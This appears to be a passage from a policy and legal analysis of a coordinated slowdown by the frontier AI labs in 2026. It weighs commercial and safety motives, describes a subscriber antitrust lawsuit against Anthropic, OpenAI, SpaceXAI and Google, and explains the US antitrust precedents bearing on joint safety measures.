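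Several critics preferred a commercial explanation. Companies that slow down together can save on computing and delay the point when a rival's better model forces them to cut prices. But a limit that applies only to the leaders lets challengers catch up. A lab six months ahead of a challenger would lose its lead if it halved its pace for a year, because it would make six months' worth of progress while the challenger made twelve. A profit-seeking leader would therefore want a limit that also bound the companies behind it, or would try to hold them back by other means, such as export controls. Amodei's wish for common standards and tighter chip controls fits that motive, but someone worried about a reckless competitor would want the same things.

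OpenAI's behaviour fits the commercial account less well. Altman said publicly that the company would not wait for an exemption, and it postponed its share sale while it worked on safety. It might have had financial reasons to postpone, but a company trying to profit from a slowdown would be unlikely to give up a large amount of new money.

The incidents probably best explain the timing of the convergence, and Anthropic mostly influenced its content. When OpenAI needed a response to its own models' behaviour, Anthropic had already published a diagnosis and soon offered a measure that OpenAI could copy. This fits Moscovici's work, since people who have heard a consistent minority may later move towards its position without crediting it. In the open-weights dispute, by contrast, no biological attack or similar event made Amodei's warnings more pressing, and no signer is known to have changed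 position.

The labs' internal documents would provide a better test. If OpenAI's staff were drafting plans for outside evaluators before 12 September, Amodei's essay only gave them an occasion to announce one. If they started drafting on 13 September, he deserves much more of the credit. A court case may eventually make such documents public.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

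Huamani set out the plaintiffs' claim that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that the coordination began with the July petition. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if progress is "slower than competition would otherwise produce". They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that self-serving deals between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

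The companies did not immediately comment, and there is no public report of a ruling on the merits. Their most obvious defence is that they never made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must plead more than similar behaviour by competitors, who may have reached the same decision separately. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, but that did not settle how much to slow down, when to start or how to check on each other. Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin work without an exemption may help this defence if he meant OpenAI's own work.

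The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that an illegal agreement needn't be written down, and that a chief executive who says "we should slow down together" is inviting competitors to respond. The labs' usual argument, that none of them can risk slowing down alone, weakens their defense. If each lab says it will slow down only when the others do, and then all of them slow down, a court may find it hard to believe they decided independently.

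### Asking for a rule and making one

The July petition is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions, gives competitors broad freedom under US law to lobby together. In 1961, the Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, when they ran a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. In 1965, it confirmed that the protection covers efforts to influence executive officials. A sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to harass a rival, is not protected, but nobody has suggested that the petition's signers didn't want the government to act.

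The same protection covers the open-weights letter and a trade association's campaign against a bill. A court might still admit a petition as evidence of the companies' intent if the alleged violation is some other conduct.

Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge some other kinds of cooperation, including many joint standards, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The labs would want that more lenient test. They could plausibly argue that shared safety testing gives customers a better product, but the same argument would be much less plausible for a bare limit on how fast models may improve.

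Good intentions would not be enough to defend a joint slowdown under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. A lab that defends a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

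Competitors also cannot make a joint restraint of trade legal by using it to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. They were free to lobby for higher fees, but the boycott was illegal. By the same reasoning, the labs may jointly ask Congress to slow AI down but may not jointly stop work until Congress agrees.

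The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could also create antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. Many governments copied the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying because the association was a private body whose members had business interests in the outcome. If frontier labs wrote a standard that kept a smaller competitor off the market, they could face a similar claim.

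The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests, using several routes that offer different degrees of protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The administration would have to want such an agreement, and its remark about moat-digging suggests that it doesn't.

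For now, a lab that wants the industry to slow down takes the least legal risk when it lobbies for a rule or slows down unconditionally. The plaintiffs say they accept decisions like Anthropic's November delay. A promise to extend the delay if OpenAI and Google did the same would be much riskier, although by Anthropic's own reasoning it would do more for safety.
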